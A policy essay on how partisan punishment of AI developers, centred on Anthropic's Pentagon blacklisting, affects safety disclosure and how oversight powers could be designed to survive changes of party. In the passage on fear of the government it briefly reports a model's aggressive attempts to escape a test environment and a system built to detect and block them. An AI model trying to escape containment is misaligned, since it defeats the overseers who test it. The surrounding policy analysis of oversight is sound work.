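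However, the Pentagon's objection was narrower than this implies, because it concerned limits on what the customer could do with Claude. An overseer usually cares more about what the developer does, such as testing for dangerous abilities and guarding the model's weights. The Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for promising those things, and the White House even sought more of them through its September safety accord.

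The two kinds of commitment overlap in how a developer trains its model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic included the company's description of the character it trains into Claude. Another developer could respond by keeping its training principles secret, and overseers would know less about why its models refuse some requests.

Employees, however, press developers to keep their limits. Nolan reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement because she thought surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". A developer that abandons its limits to please an administration may lose researchers it can't easily replace. So far, punishment has made limits on government use harder to keep, but there is little sign that it has weakened commitments to testing or security.

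### Enforcement that nobody believes

Partisan punishment can also damage oversight after a regulator has learned about a problem, because other people have to decide how seriously to take its orders. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and an honest regulator halts nine of them along with, by mistake, nine of the 90 safe ones. A hospital that hears of a halt then knows the model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, which is a good reason to stop using it.

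Now suppose that political grudges lead the regulator to halt 36 of the safe models instead of nine. It still catches the same nine dangerous ones, but only nine of its 45 halts are justified. The hospital should now put the chance that its model is dangerous at 20 percent. Although the regulator is just as good at finding dangerous models as before, the hospital has less reason to believe it and may decide to keep the model running.

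Lin similarly gave little weight to the government's security claims, partly because officials had treated Anthropic as both essential and dangerous. She also cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos after the blacklisting. Such conduct could make future judges more skeptical of the government's security warnings, even sincere ones.

Judges do not apply that skepticism automatically. The same order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguishes a 2026 case in which a federal employees' union challenged an executive order. In that case, the Ninth Circuit found hostile remarks in talking points that accompanied the executive order, but no retaliatory language in the executive order itself, and it accepted that the executive order had a legitimate basis in national security. The D.C. Circuit likewise believed the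 Pentagon about Anthropic. A regulator with sound evidence can therefore still win in court if the president shows restraint, though a judge may need longer to decide whom to believe.

The public might be harder to convince. Surveys have found that people are more lenient about breaches of norms when their own party is in power, so supporters of the opposing party may well see an honest order as partisan. But those surveys did not ask about AI regulators, and nobody seems to have measured whether the blacklisting changed how Americans see later action against AI companies. The case for this mechanism so far consists of sound reasoning and one judge's reaction.

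### Friends instead of standards

A company that fears political punishment can try to protect itself by making its models safer or by winning political allies. If officials reward loyalty more than safety, spending on donations and flattery protects the company better than spending on testing. In time, only companies without political protection would meet the overseer's standards.

Amodei described something like this in the internal memo that the press obtained. According to Nolan, he accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of giving "dictator-style praise to Trump", whereas Anthropic had not supported the president. Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

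Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his accusation is weak evidence. Altman's reply also contains a reasonable principle. A company that works with an elected government it dislikes may just be accepting the election result. If it worked only with politicians it liked, oversight would still depend on party, though in a different way.

The law firms that settled with Trump, most of them before he had issued any order against them, are better evidence that companies will make concessions in exchange for protection. Nothing they promised him made them better at practicing law. The subpoenas they later received also suggest that such protection may not last. A developer closely tied to one party would also become vulnerable when that party eventually lost an election.

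AI companies have not clearly sought protection by allying with one party. The industry's largest political groups support candidates of both parties, and OpenAI's connections to Trump's supporters did not keep the FTC from investigating it. Anthropic regained some government business because agencies wanted its Mythos model. Having a useful model seems to have protected Anthropic at least as well as a political ally would have, which is good for competition but does not reward safety.

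### Competition and fear of the government

Even if all these mechanisms are real, they may matter less than commercial pressure. A developer that delays a release to investigate a strange test result may lose customers to a competitor the same week. Developers face that pressure constantly, whereas a president has blacklisted a developer once.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Companies that could comfortably slow down alone would have less need for such tools. The statement is also evidence against the fifth premise, because Amodei wanted the government more involved five months after the company he heads was blacklisted.

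Several of the year's safety failures had ordinary causes. Anthropic attributed the incidents it revealed in July to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI labeled two of the incidents it published in October "critical", but Forlini reported that it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Haste or weak monitoring is a more likely explanation for that delay than fear of a hostile president.

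Political risk still matters because it and commercial pressure can reinforce each other. A company that already has commercial reasons to hide a finding needs only a small additional reason to do so. Politics could also mainly damage companies' relationship with the government, while competition does more harm inside the companies.

Another objection is that fear of the government makes developers more careful. Anthropic accepted security conditions in June before the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. Later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a system that detects and blocks a model's aggressive attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Companies that expected no consequences would probably do less of this, though Anthropic also had its customers and reputation to consider.

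The threat of punishment encourages a company to be careful only if care lowers its chance of being punished. If a careless company has a 30 percent chance of punishment and a careful one has a 10 percent chance, companies have a reason to be careful. If an administration will punish a disfavored company 90 percent of the time whatever it does, care does not reduce that company's risk. Nor does care reduce the risk for a favored company that the administration will never punish. Strict enforcement based on evidence can therefore make developers safer, while partisan enforcement weakens the incentive to be careful for both favored and disfavored companies.

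### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare what each developer discloses before and after political events. If fear of punishment matters, Anthropic should have become less open after February 2026 relative to developers the administration liked, and the pattern should change when the other party takes the White House. If commercial pressure matters more, companies should disclose less around major releases and fundraising, whoever is president.

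The number of published incidents would be misleading by itself. More capable agents cause more incidents, so disclosures can rise even while companies hide a growing share. Disclosures can also fall because companies have become more careful. Researchers therefore need an independent count of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep material such as activity logs and make it available to investigators on request. An investigator could use these logs to measure how long a company waited to report a problem and to identify problems it never reported.

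If a developer told the European Commission about an incident promptly but told American officials later or in less detail, its reluctance would be specific to Washington. Commercial pressure alone would not easily explain that difference, though the European legal duty to report might. The fairest comparison would therefore use incidents that the company did not have to report in either place.

Researchers could track safety commitments by counting the precise, checkable promises in each company's policies and contracts over time. A drop in promises only in government contracts would indicate fear of officials, while a drop everywhere would better fit commercial pressure. Spending on lobbying and on safety teams would help show whether companies were relying on political allies instead of safety standards, but companies rarely publish what they spend on safety teams.

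Whether enforcement has lost credibility is the easiest question to study, and researchers could do it now with a survey experiment, without waiting for an election. The survey would describe the same order against an AI company to every respondent, but randomly vary which party issued it, which party the company supported and whether respondents first read about the blacklisting. If reading about the blacklisting made people less willing to stop using a model that the government had called dangerous, that would be direct evidence of harm to oversight.

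## Designing oversight powers that survive a change of party

A government that can stop a dangerous AI model can also stop a model whose developer it dislikes. Without that power, officials could only ask a company to hold back a model that helps amateurs make pathogens. But an administration could also use it to do far more damage than Hegseth did by excluding Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, because blocking a release keeps the developer from selling the model to anyone, not just the Pentagon.

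Congress could avoid this dilemma by creating an evaluator that publishes test results and cannot block anything. Officials would find such a body harder to use against a company, but a developer in a hurry could ignore it.

Companies have their own reasons for preferring a weak overseer. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A company that officials have blacklisted can sincerely want limits on their power, but those limits would also help it sell its products, so lawmakers shouldn't treat its advice as disinterested.

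Most other remedies leave the power in place and restrict how officials use it.

### Limits on the order itself

A narrow definition of the danger stops officials from using a security power in unrelated disputes. The D.C. Circuit could uphold Anthropic's exclusion partly because § 4713 covers a risk from "any person", whereas § 3252 requires an adversary. But a narrow law may not cover a danger its drafters did not foresee. For example, a law that mentions only cyberattacks would not let officials stop a model that designs pathogens.

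A broad definition does less harm in a reporting duty than in a power to block models. A June 2026 House draft defined a "critical safety incident" without requiring that anyone was harmed, unlike the state laws that FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with. In a reporting duty, this definition would help overseers learn about near misses, but in a blocking power it would let a hostile official shut down a model over an incident that hurt nobody.

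Requiring written findings before an order makes it harder for officials to act first and choose their reasons later. Michael signed the Pentagon's risk memo three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In a useful finding, officials would name the test the model failed, the harm that could follow, and the milder measures that would not work. A precise account of how a model helps build a weapon is dangerous in itself, so officials could put those details in a classified annex for the judge and for company lawyers with security clearances. A patient official can still write a plausible finding about almost any model.

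Notice and a chance to reply protect a company from factual mistakes, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could alter an installed model. They also take time, and how much the delay matters depends on whether the model is already in use. A hearing about an unreleased model does the public little harm if the developer waits for the result, but every day of delay matters if a released model is helping criminals break into hospitals.

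Suppose one order in five is abusive, and holding a hearing before an order takes effect prevents 10 units of harm in each abusive case. The hearing is worthwhile if the delay causes less than 2.5 units of harm on average in each of the four honest cases. An unreleased model would often meet that condition, but a model already causing damage might not. If a model is already causing damage, a law could let officials halt it immediately and give notice at the same time. The halt would expire after two weeks unless officials confirmed it following a hearing. The law would also have to forbid a second halt on the same facts, or officials could keep renewing the first.

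Court review helps little if it comes too late. Anthropic sued over its exclusion on March 9 and the D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25, with the exclusion in force throughout. Congress could make a blocking order lapse after 60 days unless a judge has upheld it. Judges would then have to assess classified technical evidence quickly, and many would probably defer to the government. A dangerous model could also return to the market because a court was too busy to rule in time, so judges would need the power to extend the deadline once.

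### Limits on who decides, and for whom

A rule that applies to every developer above a threshold prevents officials from naming a single target. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any developer that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it placed developers in higher tiers based on their AI spending over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold for "large" developers at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending. Those developers would have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.

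Few companies build the most capable models, so a drafter could set a threshold that only one of them exceeds. Whatever the threshold, officials still decide which companies to inspect first. Any threshold based on money or computing power will also miss a dangerous model that someone builds with little of either.

Separating the agency that buys AI from the agency that tests it would stop officials from presenting a bargaining position as a security finding. Michael negotiated with Anthropic and also wrote the assessment that called it a threat. An outside tester would have had no stake in the contract, but it would also have known less about how soldiers use Claude, and the two agencies would have had to share classified information. Separation protects a company much better from officials in one department who hold a grudge than from a White House that holds one, because both agencies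 answer to the president.

Congress has traditionally guarded against presidential grudges by creating boards whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties. The president could fire members only for cause, which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In June 2026 the Supreme Court largely closed off this option.

### Boards after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter held one of the Democratic seats on the Federal Trade Commission, which may have no more than three commissioners from one party. Trump removed her without citing any of the causes listed in the statute, and she sued. On June 29 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause.

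The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the FTC powers that the Court considered executive: issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. A board that could block AI models would almost certainly exercise executive power too, so a president could probably dismiss its members at will.

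On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* recounts that lower courts had kept one of them, Lisa Cook, in office while she challenged her removal. The justices based this exception on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter's case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. A new AI regulator would have no such history, so Congress can't protect it just by copying the Federal Reserve's design.

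The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. The effects of such a rule depend on its wording. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to block a model. The president's allies cannot punish a company without the vote of at least one member from the other party. But the president can now fire both of those members, and the remaining three could not block any model, even a dangerous one.

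If the law instead required four-fifths of the members then serving, the remaining three could act on their own. Congress therefore has to choose between a board that a president can paralyze and one that a president can take over. A paralyzed board is safer for companies, but it is safer for the public only if partisan abuse is a greater danger than an unchecked model. The Congressional Research Service warns that these rules may also reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all.

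Congress may have more room to protect the people who run the tests. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head, or whether Congress may limit their removal. It also declined to define the full extent of executive power. A testing body that reported results and issued no orders would have a better argument for protection than a regulator. Congress could try to shield the testers while leaving the decision to block with an official who answers to the president, but this arrangement might not survive a lawsuit.

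### Do insulated agencies last longer?

Insulation means legal features that shield an agency or rule from whoever holds office. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that parties do not design agencies mainly to work well. A party that creates an agency knows its rivals will someday run it, so it adds detailed rules and protections that limit its own officials too. Opponents who can't defeat the agency demand procedures that slow it down. The result can be a structure that neither side would choose if its only goal were an effective agency.

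Moe's argument applies to the next Congress. If Democrats pass an AI law in 2027, Trump's appointees will enforce it first, so Democrats have a strong reason to restrict a power they might want their own president to use freely in 2029. They also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Moe would expect the bargaining to produce many procedures, including some added only to make the regulator fail.

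The political scientist David Lewis found that American agencies with more insulation from presidential control tend to survive longer. This suggests that insulation could help an oversight body last, but Congress may insulate the agencies that already have the broadest support, which would help them last anyway. An agency can also survive without remaining independent. The FTC still exists after *Slaughter*, but its members have lost the protection that made it independent. Evidence from agencies whose leaders had legal protection may therefore have little bearing on a regulator that Congress creates now.

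### Procedures that a successor can learn

Written criteria and records can also help the officials they are supposed to restrain. Peterson (2026) models this problem formally in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. The model covers governments that use AI to make their own administrative decisions, so it applies to regulating AI developers only by analogy.

In the model, an agency uses AI to help process cases and adopts standard criteria for checking the results. An election may later bring in a government that wants to weaken democratic checks. That government can break the law openly, or draft a doubtful action, see whether reviewers flag it, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between what reviewers pass and what they flag the "alignment surface". Officials learn more from each attempt when the criteria are more stable.

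Let F₀ be the chance that open abuse succeeds. The quieter method succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−μ), where μ grows with the amount of official business that runs through the procedure multiplied by how standardized the procedure is. The chance that at least one method succeeds is:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ)

Some invented figures show how this works. Let μ be 0 without standard criteria, 0.15 with moderate ones and 0.3 with heavy ones.

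| Standardization | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Moderate | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Heavy | 15% | 26% | 37% |

Moderate codification helps because it exposes blatant violations. Heavy codification deters few additional blatant violations, and it makes review predictable, which makes quiet abuse considerably easier. Peterson shows that if the benefits of codification diminish in this way, its effect on total risk changes direction at most once as codification increases.

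Peterson gives the example of an executive who wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a bureaucracy staffed by people, many officials would have to interpret rules selectively, and some would refuse or leak. An AI system could produce consistent justifications for every case.

The analogy with AI oversight is fairly close in one respect, because an official who wants to exclude a developer can study the Pentagon's memo and the D.C. Circuit's opinion to see what passed. But a regulator that deals with a handful of developers makes few decisions, so officials have few chances to experiment. If the agency in the example handled one-sixth as much business, the total risk would fall from 22 percent with moderate standardization to 19 percent with heavy standardization, so stricter procedures would still help.

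Peterson also distinguishes auditability, which lets outsiders check a decision, from standardization, which makes approval predictable to insiders. In the model, more auditability always reduces risk. Separating reviewers from the officials who carry out decisions also helps, as do faster remedies. For an AI regulator, this is a reason to give the judge earlier drafts of a blocking order along with the final version. A finding would look much weaker if the drafts showed that its reasons had changed four times before the agency's lawyers approved it. The drawback is that officials might become less candid with their lawyers.

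### Three bills, one department

All three federal proposals current in December 2026 would place the power to block models under the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Their wording may still change. According to press releases carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of the updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

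| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who can stop a model | A new Commerce regulator | A new Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |
| Grounds | Danger, without binding federal safety standards | No approval for release | Unacceptable danger; models must also meet government standards |

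The FRONTIER Act keeps officials from conducting the tests themselves, which makes it harder for them to invent a bad result. However, a judge would have no binding federal safety standards to compare a blocking order with, so an official could treat the same test result as acceptable at one company and dangerous at another.

The MONITOR Act's licensing rule covers every advanced model, so officials could not use the rule itself to single out one developer, but they could do so by delaying a decision. A company can't sell its model while it waits for approval, and an official who dislikes the company could keep asking for more information. A deadline for the regulator to approve the model or refuse it with reasons would remedy this. If the regulator missed the deadline, it would be better to send the application straight to a judge than to approve the model automatically, since automatic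 approval might let a dangerous model through when the regulator is understaffed.

The SAFE draft would give judges clear standards to apply. But it puts the evaluators, the standards and the decision under one department, so an administration that wanted to hurt a developer would need fewer people to cooperate. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let the government's testing center require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Uniform limits could be a valuable safety measure, but if officials could set a different limit for each company, they could hold back a disfavored developer without blocking a release.

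The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The early start is reasonable because an emergency could happen before then. But it also means that the power an administration could most easily abuse might take effect before the standards meant to constrain it, and the first administration to hold that power would be the one that blacklisted Anthropic.

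Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills doesn't cover appeals. Where a statute provides no special procedure, a company can usually challenge a final order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions but sets no deadline for them to rule. A company still waiting for a license has no final order to challenge. It could sue over unreasonable delay, but that lawsuit may take months. A short deadline for review would improve all three bills, especially the MONITOR Act.

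The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision depends less on who is president than the rest of the draft does. A hospital could sue a developer whose model attacked its computers, even if the administration was friendly to the developer. But lawsuits come after the damage, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

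### Narrowing the supply chain laws

None of this would stop a future defense secretary from excluding a developer as Hegseth excluded Anthropic, because he relied on older procurement laws. According to R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the Pentagon could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract instead. It already had an agreement with xAI, and OpenAI and Google were close to working on classified systems.

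R Street, a free-market think tank, also warned that the government had damaged a power it needs against infiltration by adversaries. If contractors come to see a designation as a negotiating tactic, they may respond less urgently to the next one, even if it concerns a compromised foreign supplier. People who care mainly about national security therefore have their own reason to limit the law.

Representative Liccardo's proposed limit on the Defense Production Act would not change the supply chain laws. The annual defense bill could amend them, and Senator Kelly promised to address the blacklisting in that bill. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the most useful change would be for Congress to specify in § 4713 that a vendor's open refusal of a contract term is not, by itself, evidence that the vendor will "manipulate" its product.

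The Pentagon would still need a way to keep products with unacceptable limits out of its subcontractors' systems. It could require every contractor on a weapons system to use only models without such limits. That would exclude Claude from the system without calling Anthropic a saboteur, and would apply equally to a competitor with the same restrictions. The department would lose a quick way to remove a supplier that it sincerely distrusts but cannot prove anything against, and that loss would matter in wartime.

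### Overseers outside Washington

Having several overseers also protects against federal neglect or abuse. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If a president dissolved the federal testing center, developers would still have duties under these laws.

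This protection has a partisan tilt, since Democrats governed all three states when they passed the laws. Having more overseers also means having more officials who might hold a grudge. If ten states each had a 2 percent chance of punishing a particular developer during a presidential term, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 percent. State penalties usually hurt a developer less than a national ban, but it can't ignore a penalty from California.

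The dispute over federal preemption is about whether a national law should override state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override them. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to LawAI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Opposition came from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

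Obernolte and Trahan's July bill limited preemption to three functions and left states free to regulate how companies deploy models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Two days later, the coalition whose letter ARI published asked Congress for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By late November, the technology industry had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). None of the three bills current in December would override stronger state laws.

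The industry's best argument is that a model is the same product in every state. If two states demand incompatible tests, a developer must satisfy both or leave one market, and the tests may add nothing to safety. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the July bill, made a version of this argument when he praised its "clear, uniform" standards (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

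If Congress replaces state AI laws with a federal one and a later president stops enforcing it, developers will have no American overseer. Congress could reduce this risk by overriding a state rule only while a federal regulator actively performs the same function. Companies would have uniform rules as long as the regulator did its job, although they would probably sue over whether it was doing so.

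The European Union is a different kind of backup because its officials don't depend on either American party. It can require reports from developers and restrict what they sell in Europe. It has much less influence over a model that an American company uses only internally, or that the Pentagon runs on its own systems. European officials may also have commercial or political disagreements with American companies, so a developer might not consider them impartial.

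Private auditors can keep working through an election, and they make it harder for an official to control a test's result. But the companies they examine usually pay them, which is a weakness. Government licensing, which the June draft included, would help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors. It would also let officials punish a developer indirectly by threatening the license of any auditor that cleared its models, much as New York's financial regulator allegedly pressured the NRA's insurers. Auditors would therefore need the same right as developers to be given reasons for a decision and to appeal it.

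### Who should answer to voters?

The case against insulation is that it takes an important matter out of voters' control. In a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, Smith (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* because it recognizes the removal power of "any president", including one that conservatives oppose. If advanced AI changes work, war and medicine as much as its developers expect, few government decisions will matter more than how to oversee it. A board that voters could not replace might keep useful models off the market for years, or allow dangerous ones.

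Insulated officials can also come under the influence of the industry they regulate. AI developers have more money and technical staff than any agency is likely to have, and they will keep lobbying long after the public stops paying attention. The president's power to fire a captured regulator is a useful check. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known the president would control them. On that view, the proper remedy is for Congress to delegate less. But Gorsuch also noted that a president would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back, which is a reason to write limits into an AI law from the start.

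This argument is strongest against supermajority boards, which let a minority party stop a policy that voters supported, and much weaker against written findings, hearings and court review. Voters can reasonably decide how strict AI oversight should be, but an election does not show whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. A president elected to slow AI development could still ask Congress for a general limit, which would also bind developers friendly to the president.
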